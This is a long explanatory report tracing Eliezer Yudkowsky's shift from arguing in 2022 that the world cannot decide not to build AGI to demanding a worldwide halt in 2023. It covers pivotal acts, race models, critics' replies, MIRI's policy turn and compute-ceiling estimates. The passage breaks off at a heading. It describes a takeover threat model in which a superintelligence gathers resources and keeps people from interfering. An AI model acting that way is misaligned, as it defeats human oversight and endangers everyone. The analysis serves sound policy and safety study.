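# Eliezer Yudkowsky on halting AGI: from "we can't just decide not to build it" (2022) to "shut it all down" (2023)

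## The 2022 argument that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence. In 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It first aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003, by MIRI's account, the institute turned to alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend.

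Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that humans can. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans, individually and collectively, at nearly every intellectual task. Yudkowsky expects AGI to lead to superintelligence, and he expects a superintelligence made with anything like present methods to kill everyone. He holds that a capable system can have any goal, and that nearly every goal gives it reason to gather resources and keep people from interfering. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he thinks nobody would survive this one to learn from it. Many researchers reject this belief, but the rest of this report considers what to do if it is true.

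In June 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI. In March 2023 he called in TIME magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI models. Such a halt would be very close to deciding not to build AGI. Whether he contradicted himself depends on three separate questions: whether a halt would work if governments adopted it, whether they will adopt it, and whether to demand it even if they won't.

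### Why restraint only buys time

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022) lists 43 points on why he expects AGI to be fatal. In item 4, he writes that the world can't just "decide not to build AGI", because "GPUs are everywhere" and researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them.

Companies train AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are sold on the open market, so an agreement among a few owners would not be enough to stop AGI. Better algorithms also reach the same capability with less computing power. In a September 2021 group chat, whose transcript MIRI published that November, Yudkowsky explained why he expected the algorithms to keep leaking out. Researchers earn status and salaries by publishing, he said, and they give more away at each step from an internal result to a demonstration, a paper, the code and finally the model. He described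 the time remaining before AGI as a common resource that researchers have an incentive to use up.

To illustrate how the two trends combine, suppose that the computing power needed for AGI halves every year while every firm's supply doubles. A firm with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power can then build AGI two years after the leader could, and a firm with a 256th can do so after four. If the leader holds back, neither date changes, and AGI is delayed only until the strongest actor that does not hold back can build it.

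Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He gives no derivation, and his figures vary: elsewhere in the list the interval is six months or three years, and in the chat it is "3 months or 2 years". This inconsistency does not weaken the argument much, because the argument requires only that the interval be shorter than the time needed to solve alignment, which Yudkowsky thought would take far longer than two years. He writes that ordinary human science would solve it given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he thinks the world will get neither.

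So he argues that if all the powerful actors refrain together, they postpone the deadline but do not remove it, unless hardware and software progress are "both brought to complete severe halts across the whole Earth".

The invented figures also show why he asks for so much. If only chip supply or only algorithms were frozen, progress in the other would still let the firm with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power build AGI, in four years instead of two. If both were frozen, the firm would never get there, provided that no country stayed outside the freeze. Yudkowsky does not spell out that a freeze on progress stops only those who could not yet build AGI when it began, so anyone who already had enough chips would also have to be kept from using them.

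Item 4 is therefore a narrower claim than its opening words suggest. Yudkowsky grants that a complete halt would work, but he does not argue that one is unachievable. Most of the disagreement in 2022 was about whether it was.

### "Burn all GPUs"

If restraint only buys time, someone has to use the time for something. One natural thought is to build a weak, harmless AI and stop there. Yudkowsky answers in item 5 that a sponge is also very safe, and that owning a sponge does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. (He uses Facebook's laboratory throughout as the example of a large actor whose leaders openly disdain talk of AGI safety.)

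He concludes in item 6 that the leader needs to perform a pivotal act, a single large action, done with an aligned AGI, that stops anyone else from building a lethal one. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", using tiny machines that the AGI designs and sends out to find every GPU in the world. He says he does not advocate this. He chose it because every real pivotal act he knows of is outside what people will discuss in public, whereas he can disown this one if somebody takes offence, and it only slightly overstates the power required. He also uses the example to test alignment proposals. Many of them, he says, involve either a system too weak to shut down all the world's GPUs or one that the proposed method could not align.

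In item 7, Yudkowsky rules out a cleverer act that would need less power. He argues that stopping every other AGI project on Earth takes a great deal of power, and that weakness can't be what makes a system that powerful safe. If there were a weak act that people could carry out themselves, they could do it today without waiting for AGI. He grants that setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to improve public debate would be "cool", but says it would not stop Facebook, or some open-source group a year later.

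Burning all GPUs is the hardware half of item 4's exception, imposed by a machine instead of by governments. Yudkowsky had set aside a political halt because he thought the world would not do it. The technical halt he arrived at instead depended on solving alignment first, and he thought the world was not on course to do that either.

### What he had said in 2021

Yudkowsky had already made this argument more bluntly in the September 2021 chat. When a participant asked whether his outlook was grim for technical or social reasons, he replied, "Technical difficulties". He said that neither a handful of cooperating projects nor a handful of major governments "who aren't willing to start nuclear wars over things" could prevent somebody else from building AGI soon afterwards.

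The participant objected that this sounded like a coordination problem after all, in which all of humanity fails to agree not to build something. Yudkowsky replied that he had not been considering a humanity with a telepathic hive mind. He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only in one hidden base, "but Earth was never going to go down that route".

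The participant had a point. Whether the problem counts as technical or political depends on what one holds fixed, and Yudkowsky assumed only as much political cooperation as he found plausible. The remark about nuclear war applies only to governments that will not risk war over AGI, and he did not explore what governments willing to risk it could achieve. Eighteen months later, in TIME, he asked governments to be willing to take that risk.

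Another participant wondered whether stirring up public fear might make all such projects harder. "What does it buy us?" Yudkowsky asked. He questioned whether the delay would be three months, at a tremendous loss of goodwill, or two years, and what it would be for "if we all die at the end". He also thought the fear could backfire, because the public might block the one project able to use a breakthrough in alignment, or officials might treat the fear as a reason for their own country to get AGI first.

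A participant pointed out that public hostility had surely slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had steered that hostility towards a good end, and that it allowed no beneficial uses and drove the science into other countries. His reply is a fair warning to anyone with a subtle plan to shape public opinion, but it hardly addresses the participant's point about the length of the delay.

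Yudkowsky was less dismissive of cooperation in the preface he added to the transcript. Andrew Critch, another researcher on AI risk, had reminded him that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it impossible will not try. Yudkowsky accepted this, and he thought some of the leading people at the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world. His pessimism was about what happens once the technology has spread beyond them. Even then, he thought it better for the world to end a year later than at once. "Maybe the horse will sing", he added, alluding to the old story of a condemned man who promises to teach the king's horse to sing in exchange for a year's reprieve, since a lot can happen in that time.

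### Is a delay worth having?

If an extra year is worth having because an unexpected solution might turn up, it is hard to see why a year won by public pressure should count for so little. lc, a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, made the case for delay in April 2022, two months before Yudkowsky's list appeared. lc pointed out that Israel maintains missile defences against a future Iranian bomb but also sabotages facilities, presses its allies for sanctions and tries to get nuclear scientists to defect. Its strategists would not be swayed by the reply that Iran will get the bomb eventually. lc argued that the more hopeless people find alignment, the more effort they should put into delay, yet found the idea close to taboo among people who had devoted their careers to the problem.

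lc had tried it on a small scale, by going into the chat server of EleutherAI, a non-profit collective that releases large language models, and arguing with its members for about an hour. Some conceded that publishing one of their technical advances had been a mistake. That is thin evidence. The members already took the danger seriously, lc did not know whether the conversation had any lasting effect, and a commenter warned that most researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share their views.

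Other commenters anticipated the premises of item 4. One wrote that Iran has a limited number of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, whereas AI has endless researchers and GPUs. lc agreed in principle that delaying tactics would probably fail if it became common knowledge that anyone could build AGI for between one and ten billion dollars, but did not believe that this point had come. lc thought that only a few laboratories were producing the insights that mattered, and that it was possible to talk to their staff. On this view, Yudkowsky's premise about algorithms describes a later stage of the race, and what people did in the meantime would affect how soon that stage arrived.

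In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts quotes item 4 in full and argues that even a short delay would be valuable. She concedes that huge efforts might gain only a couple of years, but one year is eight billion person-years, and people need to use only a small fraction of them well. A year might also give people the chance to gain more time, since relations between governments shift and public opinion can change within weeks, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. She suspects that people usually dismiss such delays out of a bad habit of treating any delay that cannot last for ever as no delay at all.

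She also answers the worry that nobody can steer public fear. Speeding up one particular thing requires understanding it, she argues, but ignorant regulation slows down broad areas of activity every day, usually by accident. This seems right for a blunt slowdown, but it does not address Yudkowsky's other fear, that an alarmed government will start a crash programme of its own.

All of this is consistent with item 4, where Yudkowsky himself says that restraint delays the deadline. He and Grace disagree about how much a delay is worth when nobody has a plan for using it.

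### Would everyone else build it?

Item 4 needs more than actors who are able to build AGI. At least one of them must also choose to. Grace doubts that this follows, and uses a simple game to show why. Two players each hold ten units of wealth, and each decides whether to build at a cost of one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In what she calls a suicide race, everyone loses everything if anybody builds. Her third version sets the chance of that disaster at one half. These are the payoffs to one of the players:

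| Who builds | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This player only | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| The other player only | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Whatever the other player does, each player is better off building in the arms race and not building in the suicide race. At even odds, each player's best move is to copy the other, so mutual restraint holds as long as each expects it of the other. With the same payoffs, each player should always build if the probability is below 45%, and neither should ever build if it is above 90%.

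If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, then, nobody has a reason to race, but players act on the odds they believe in. He said in the chat that many of the actors of 2021 were keen to build AGI because they expected it to be exciting or profitable and did not expect it to destroy the world. Grace thinks people are easier to convince than that, and cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. In her game, however, those odds are still well within the range where everyone builds.

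She warns that the payoffs are made up, and a more elaborate model of hers points the other way. In that model, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also benefits its rival. Even if the chance of doom is only 7% and the rival spends nothing on safety, a player does best by putting everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Item 4 offers little more than the existence of competitors, and the two models together show that this is not enough to establish a race, though they do not establish that restraint is stable.

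History gives Grace a second line of attack. People often talk as if any valuable technology must arrive, yet she lists many that caution or ethics have held back:

- American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work, followed by guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.
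- Nuclear power, genetically modified food, gene drives and geoengineering have all, in her estimation, moved far more slowly than they could have.
- Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of humans, although a country that modified its people's genes might gain an advantage over others.

She adds that valuable inventions can stall even when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

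This is a strong answer to fatalism about technology but a weaker one to item 4, because most of these restraints could be broken occasionally without disaster, and were. Somebody in China edited the genes of human babies and went to prison for it, and the general restraint survived. On Yudkowsky's premises, a single breach kills everyone, and falling costs bring a breach within reach of more people each year. The cases also differ in how much anyone had to give up. In another 2022 discussion, one reader brought up the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which the use of ozone-destroying chemicals fell by 99.7%, and a second replied that those chemicals had never mattered much to the economy and were easy to replace.

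### Which long shot?

On 12 August 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a point-by-point response to Yudkowsky's list, without signing their opinions individually. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) later collected the post with the team's related work. Item 4 was among the points that most divided them. Three of the four published comments on it were marked "unclear" and one "mostly disagree". One member thought cooperation among Western AI laboratories was feasible and perhaps enough to end the period of greatest danger. Another said that extreme things can happen in world politics when circumstances are extreme enough. The member who mostly disagreed did so "more on principle than via seeing a stable solution".

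The exercise is flawed as a verdict on the argument. Everyone had read the full list at some point, but some rated the items from one-line summaries, and the summary of item 4 was only that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. It left out the five other actors and the exception for a complete halt. A pact among Western laboratories is the kind of restraint by leading actors that Yudkowsky says will not last. It could succeed only if the next builder were far behind or the laboratories solved alignment quickly.

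The team disagreed much more firmly with item 6. Most thought that something must end the period of danger, but that it need not be a sudden act by a small group. They thought people could do it at ordinary human speed, through regulation and better evidence of the risk, perhaps with help from narrow AI systems that lack dangerous abilities. One question that divided them was whether global cooperation is so hard that only an AGI with powerful new technology could bring it about.

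Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher and frequent critic of Yudkowsky, had addressed the same point in June in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), where he accepts much of item 4. He writes that not building powerful AI is a difficult policy problem and needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to defect was much smaller. In 2019 he had put the odds of humanity meeting such a challenge at 50-50, but he lowered them after seeing the response to COVID-19.

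But he thinks it is a mistake to look for a pivotal act. Aligned AI systems could lower the risk gradually, by speeding up alignment research and by demonstrating convincingly what unaligned systems do. A laboratory strong enough to take away the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would rightly treat it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how forcefully they would respond.

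Christiano writes that a political agreement to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but that its probability "still seems much higher than Eliezer's overall probabilities of survival". This objection is strong because it holds even if every premise of item 4 is true. If GPUs are everywhere, algorithms spread, and a partial halt only delays disaster, a complete halt could still be a better bet than aligning a superhuman AI at the first attempt and then using it to overpower every government on Earth. Christiano says that preferring the AI plan takes extreme confidence about the details of politics, and he sees no sign that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to have it. He admits that he is no expert on the subject himself, and he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them.

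Grace similarly complains of a double standard. People in her circle responded to the enormous difficulty of alignment with enthusiasm for enormous efforts, but treated the difficulty of slowing AI down as a reason to drop the subject. If Yudkowsky had taken that attitude to alignment in 2005, she writes, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up. MIRI's later account of its own thinking supports her complaint. MIRI wrote that the obstacles to an enforceable international agreement had seemed so obvious that it long had "much more hope" in a solution that involved alignment, despite how little technical progress anyone had made.

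## What changed between June 2022 and March 2023

In February 2023, Yudkowsky still put what little hope he had in a technical solution. That month he went on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. The hosts wanted to discuss ChatGPT and came away shaken. One of them asked why everyone building AI couldn't just agree to be careful, when the world had so far avoided destroying itself with nuclear weapons.

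Yudkowsky replied that AI was a lot harder, because everyone knows what nuclear weapons do and nobody profits from setting off a few of them. He asked his listeners to imagine that people could make a nuclear weapon from a billion pounds of laundry detergent. The pile spits out gold as it grows, until at some size it ignites the atmosphere and kills everyone. Nobody can calculate that size, and the companies collecting the gold do not want to hear about the danger.

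He conceded that politics might work if scientists could calculate the fatal size and all gave politicians the same answer. Without that, he did not know how anyone would convince them. He also did not expect people to learn from a smaller disaster, since the United States had lost a million people to COVID-19 and, in his view, had learned very little.

Yudkowsky asked how the United States and China could ever come to sign a treaty under which both would use nuclear weapons against Russia if Russia built too large a GPU cluster. He said that anyone hoping for a political solution "has frankly not understood the technical problem". In his view, such people think they only have to stop some bad actor, and do not see how easy it becomes to destroy the world with AI. He added that technical problems at least have solutions in principle.

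Yet he already thought a halt would be right. When a host asked what he would do with godlike control over AI research for the 2020s, he said he would shut down all the large GPU clusters, but he could not see how that would happen in the real world.

### Five weeks in early 2023

On 29 March, about five weeks after the podcast, Yudkowsky demanded much the same treaty in the TIME essay, with conventional airstrikes in place of nuclear weapons. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March. In the essay he quotes an email that his partner sent him two days after the release, about watching GPT-4 "blow away those standardized tests" on the day her daughter lost a tooth. He writes that once insiders are grieving because their children may not grow up, the time for "political chess" is over.

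The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, then published the pause letter, asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky called this better than nothing but did not sign, because he thought the institute was understating the danger and asking for too little. The letter gave him an occasion to say what he would ask for instead, but it does not explain why he now thought it worth asking.

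ChatGPT came too early to explain the change in these five weeks. OpenAI had released it in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months, according to a later MIRI newsletter. It may well have prepared the public for the essay, but Yudkowsky had already seen its success when he dismissed political solutions on Bankless.

### What he said had changed his mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Yudkowsky the day after the essay appeared. Patel said that governments probably wouldn't adopt such a treaty, and asked what the goal was in writing the essay. Yudkowsky answered that he too had thought it very unlikely, but his friends kept telling him that people outside the tech industry were open to stopping. He had assumed that the idea "had no popular support", and said he might have been wrong. He said it seemed foolish and undignified not even to try to say what ought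 to be done.

Yudkowsky gives the same account in the essay. Friends had recently told him that when people outside the AI industry first hear about the risk of extinction, they react with "maybe we should not build AGI, then". This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was saner than any reaction he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the problem seriously.

The two statements agree, and both date from the week of the change, so they deserve more weight than explanations other people worked out years later. But the evidence behind them was slight. Yudkowsky was relying on what friends had told him about other people, and when Patel asked whether anyone in government had contacted him and seemed to grasp the problem, he said no. The response to his Bankless appearance may also have encouraged him, though he does not name it as a reason. He had described the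 appearance as an experiment in saying what he thought and seeing what happened, and MIRI later wrote that the reception had been better than it expected.

Patel suggested waiting for a more alarming system, such as GPT-6, so that people would not think Yudkowsky was crying wolf. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know what even GPT-5 could do, and that by the time it arrived, systems like GPT-4 might be in everything and harder to stop. He also expected training algorithms to keep improving under any limit on computing power, so a limit set at the level of GPT-5 would leave less time before the permitted systems became dangerous than one set now. In item 4 of the 2022 list, he had given improving algorithms as a reason to expect little from restraint, but he now used them to argue for imposing a limit early.

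He also had an answer to his own question from the 2021 chat about what a delay would achieve. He told Patel that a few years would not be enough to solve alignment, and that he would use the time to make people smarter, so that they would have a better chance of solving it than anyone alive today. He listed several ways to try, from brain training to running simulated copies of human brains on computers. He called them "Hail Mary passes", meaning desperate long shots, but they gave a halt some purpose beyond waiting for luck.

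In the comments on a copy of MIRI's later strategy update, one reader asked why people should campaign for a halt first instead of working directly on human enhancement. The reader argued that an existing research field could make the most of a pause that turned out to be short or fragile. Another replied that serious enhancement was decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years away. If that is right, the enhancement plan depends on a halt.

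### He still expected the world to refuse

On 31 March, after critics accused him of proposing nuclear strikes, Yudkowsky added a clarification. He wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his policy: "I expect that we all die." He had spent twenty years trying to find other options, mainly because he doubted this one was really available, though he also thought it was horrible.

Yudkowsky did allow that if a lot of people one day decided they did not want to die, a coalition of nuclear powers could impose the halt even if Russia refused to join. He called this extraordinary, but said a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible.

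By March 2023, Yudkowsky thought a treaty to halt AGI was worth demanding, even though he expected governments to refuse. His forecast had hardly changed. In February he had asked how the world could get to such a treaty, and in March his only answer was that people might wake up.

### Had he run out of technical hope?

Yudkowsky already despaired of alignment before June 2022, so despair probably doesn't explain the change, although it might seem a simpler explanation than a few friends' reports. In a post published on 1 April 2022, usually called "Death with Dignity", he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should aim to die with more dignity. Because it appeared on April Fools' Day, readers were unsure how much of it was a joke, but he was still talking in these terms on Bankless a year later. He measured dignity by humanity's odds of survival, so anything that improves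 those odds adds dignity, even if they remain low. Demanding a treaty that will probably never exist makes sense by this standard, and he appealed to dignity again when Patel asked him why he had bothered.

Despair alone does not explain the change, though, because the dates do not fit. He wrote the post two months before the 2022 list, in which he still set aside a political halt. MIRI had already said in December 2020 that its main research programme had "largely failed". In February 2023 he still said that if there was any hope at all, he suspected it lay in a technical solution.

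But losing one hope can make another look better by comparison. Suppose that a treaty has a 1% chance of saving the world. Somebody who gives alignment research a 5% chance will work on alignment, and somebody who gives it half a percent should work on the treaty, even though the treaty is no more likely than before. (These figures are invented.)

When MIRI (2024) explained its own turn to policy in January 2024, it wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. It said it had changed its mind because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because its attempts to communicate the danger had gone moderately well. In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky guessed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median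 forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

In June 2022, Yudkowsky could have accepted Christiano's similar argument for a political agreement without learning anything new about the public. He did not, which suggests that he then thought an agreement had almost no chance, and that the friends' reports mattered because they made him think it slightly more likely.

### Did the facts change?

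Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long taken part in these debates, later pointed out on LessWrong that the field's silence about a pause extended well beyond Yudkowsky. Dai wrote that for its first twenty years or so, the field was almost united behind trying to build a safe superintelligence without bothering to coordinate a pause. Apart from his own posts, the closest he could find to an earlier case for a pause was a lukewarm 2013 article by the writer Brian Tomasik. Another reader, reviewing the TIME essay in January 2025, had already made a similar search and found only the anonymous participant in the 2021 chat, lc's post and Grace's article.

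One reply attributed the silence to assumptions that had turned out to be wrong. People had not expected computing power to be a bottleneck. If AGI needs no unusual hardware, enforcing a global ban means monitoring everyone who owns a computer, but if it needs huge numbers of specialised chips, governments can monitor the chips. People had also expected AI to go from unimpressive to superhuman so quickly that the public would never have years to talk to capable machines and decide to stop. The reply cited an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky predicted that most people would not see AGI coming until it had practically arrived. A third assumption was that public discussion might spread dangerous ideas about how to build AGI, in which case a campaign for a pause would only draw attention to them.

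This account plausibly explains why a halt became easier to imagine, but it is less convincing about the field as a whole. Someone in the thread replied that Christiano had never shared these assumptions, and that although views like his spread through the 2010s, including among safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, nobody began a serious campaign for a pause.

It also fits Yudkowsky's statements poorly. He never said in early 2023 that he had discovered that chips were scarce. On Bankless he said that making ChatGPT had taken giant GPU farms and that he doubted secret government laboratories could have done it, but in the same interview he called the ingredients of a dangerous AI "fairly widespread". He knew how much hardware ChatGPT had required but did not yet draw the political conclusion from it.

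GPT-4 is a better candidate. Yudkowsky told Patel that in some ways it had gone a bit further than he thought existing methods would. MIRI wrote that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and GPT-4 made it seem more plausible to some of its staff that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. MIRI counted this only as bad news. It did suggest that less time was left, but it also strengthened the case for the kind of halt Yudkowsky asked for. If AGI mostly requires more computing power, limiting computing power does more good than it would if AGI required a new idea, which could come from anywhere.

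### A new audience

Perhaps Yudkowsky's beliefs barely changed, and he only began telling the public what he had long thought. He wrote the 2022 list mainly for people who already worried about AI, and the essay for readers of a news magazine. His wish on Bankless to shut down the large GPU clusters fits this reading. So does a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. The commenter had always understood the older plan, to build a safe AI before anyone built an unsafe one, as very bad but better than every alternative. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's idea of a good approach was the one in his fiction, where a world deliberately stopped its computing progress.

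He also had a reason for his earlier reticence. He told the Bankless hosts about a conference on AI risk, attended by Elon Musk, where he had thought powerful people might finally be noticing the danger. It led to OpenAI, which he considered close to the worst possible response. A participant in Dai's thread remembered reading, though not where, that people at MIRI had deliberately avoided much public attention because of reactions like this.

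But the Bankless audience were outsiders too. He told them he had "no winning strategy" and asked little more of them than not to make things worse. Five weeks later he asked another lay audience for a worldwide halt. What had changed was his view of what such people might support, which points back to his friends' reports as the explanation.

### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI's new strategy put this change of priorities into practice. The first of its three objectives was to increase the chance of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The second was to explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the first, and the third was research. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt development quickly if they later changed their minds. This gives the campaign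 something to achieve even if Yudkowsky's forecast is right.

Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive, supported the strategy with evidence that Yudkowsky did not have in March 2023. Prominent AI scientists and the heads of the leading companies had spoken publicly about extinction. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking each guest for the probability that AI would lead to doomsday. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

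Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, recorded her disagreement in a footnote. She thought MIRI was best at research, and that persuading decision-makers at the AI laboratories would achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Three months later, in *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) announced that Thiergart was leading a small new team on the technical side of AI regulation, which MIRI hoped to expand to five to eight people. He traced MIRI's "new wave of public outreach" to the TIME essay. By May, MIRI had also adopted the essay's slogan. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) described the objective as "Shut it Down" and said nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would prevent humanity's destruction.

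In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai complains that some people changed their minds about a pause without publicly admitting that they had been wrong, and that this makes others more likely to repeat the mistake. He credits Yudkowsky with now trying hard to change the plan of racing to build a safe AI first. MIRI says openly that it changed its mind, but it presents its earlier preference as a response to obvious difficulties. Yudkowsky's admission to Patel covers only his estimate of public opinion.

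Another participant in the thread asked what anyone could have done about a pause before there was an AI race. Dai suggested that they could have warned that alignment research might fail, discouraged plans to build a world-changing AI without public consent, and gathered people and money for a later campaign. The participant replied that some of this had happened, and concluded that supporting a pause only really makes sense once there is a race to oppose. That may excuse the lack of a campaign, but people could have worked out how to enforce a pause before a race began.

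## What the TIME essay proposed, and whether it answers the 2022 argument

In item 4 of his 2022 list, Yudkowsky allowed that restraint could do more than delay AGI, but only if hardware and software progress both stopped completely and everywhere. Most of the measures in the TIME essay correspond to something in that earlier argument. They would do a lot to stop hardware progress but much less to stop software progress.

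### The measures

Yudkowsky first asks for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. By the reasoning in item 4, a single exempt military laboratory could defeat the halt. He also writes that if the policy starts in the United States, China needs to see that the United States is not seeking an advantage but trying to prevent something that would kill everyone in both countries. China would be unlikely to believe this if the Pentagon continued its own training runs.

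He would then shut down all the large GPU clusters, the groups of linked chips companies use to train their most capable models, and track every GPU sold. Both measures address his 2022 point that "GPUs are everywhere". The shutdown would deal with existing clusters, and tracking would make it hard to assemble new ones in secret. In the essay, he does not say what to do about chips that people already own in small numbers.

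The chips that companies use for the largest training runs come from a very narrow supply chain, although ordinary GPUs are everywhere. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that this supply chain makes a halt easier than one might expect. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published in September 2025. According to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same site, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of their most advanced processors. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

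Yudkowsky also proposed multinational agreements to keep companies from moving banned work abroad. If a country outside the agreements built a cluster anyway, he argued, member countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky proposes a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and he would lower it over the years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". His 2022 argument required software progress to stop, whereas this ceiling is only meant to offset it, and the essay does not propose forbidding researchers to look for better algorithms or publish them.

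### How fast would the ceiling have to fall?

Yudkowsky gives no figures, but if the computing power needed for a given capability shrinks by a factor of *r* each year, a ceiling of *C* operations must fall to *C*/*r*ⁿ after *n* years to keep that capability out of reach.

The standard estimate of *r* used to be three, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations has to fall to about 4 × 10²² after five years. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho raised his best guess to a factor of about ten a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two and fifty. At ten, the ceiling has to fall to 10²⁰, about 400 times lower than at three.

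The table estimates when such a limit would reach ordinary computers by comparing them with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that costs about $30,000. According to the annotated treaty, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, so one could perform about 3 × 10²² in a year. Ordinary processors are tens to thousands of times slower at AI work, and the table assumes a home computer a hundred times slower. It also assumes a ceiling that starts at 10²⁵ operations.

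| Yearly reduction in computing power needed | Ceiling after five years | Years until one H100 could reach the ceiling in a year of running | Years until a home computer could |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3 × 10²³ | 8.3 | 15 |
| 3× | 4 × 10²² | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| 10× | 10²⁰ | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 50× | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 2.7 |

By Ho's best guess, governments would have to start monitoring home computers in less than five years. By then, the machines that matter would be everywhere, as Yudkowsky said in item 4 that they already were.

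These dates are rough. A home computer may lack the memory to train a large model, which would make the dates later. Better hardware would make them earlier, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. But the main uncertainty is *r*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds yearly reductions from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, though it calls its method "quite unreliable". At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets about 1.6 when he holds the data and the size of the model fixed. Ho suspects most of the progress comes from better data.

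A halt might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations that save more computing power in larger training runs. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern is general, progress has been fast partly because companies kept building bigger models, and a ceiling on computing power would prevent much of that progress.

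Ho takes this seriously but is not convinced. The study extrapolates from small experiments to runs 100,000 times larger, and models have recently kept improving without much growth in training computation. Research would also probably slow down after governments had closed the large clusters and companies had lost most of their reason to pay for it, though nobody has measured by how much.

### What the delay is for

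How much the ceiling has to slow AI development depends on how long the halt has to last. The essay does not mention the plan to make people smarter that Yudkowsky described to Patel. The closest it comes is a single exception he says he might make if he had complete freedom to write the laws, for AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology. They could not be trained on text from the internet or to the point where they start talking or planning. Such systems could plausibly help with human enhancement, though he does not give that as the reason, and he would drop the exception if it complicated matters at all.

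Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, give the delay a more conventional purpose, solving alignment, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft agreement would halt AI progress for as long as that takes, potentially decades. Countries might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and a cautious, internationally monitored project existed to build one. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

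Yudkowsky thought safety could easily take thirty years. The ceiling would stay out of reach of home computers for that long only if algorithmic progress slowed to a factor of about 1.4 a year, which is below even Gundlach's estimate. The essay's proposal therefore relies on the halt also suppressing research. Otherwise, the falling ceiling is a delay of the kind item 4 describes, and probably too short for either plan.

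### Countries that refuse to sign

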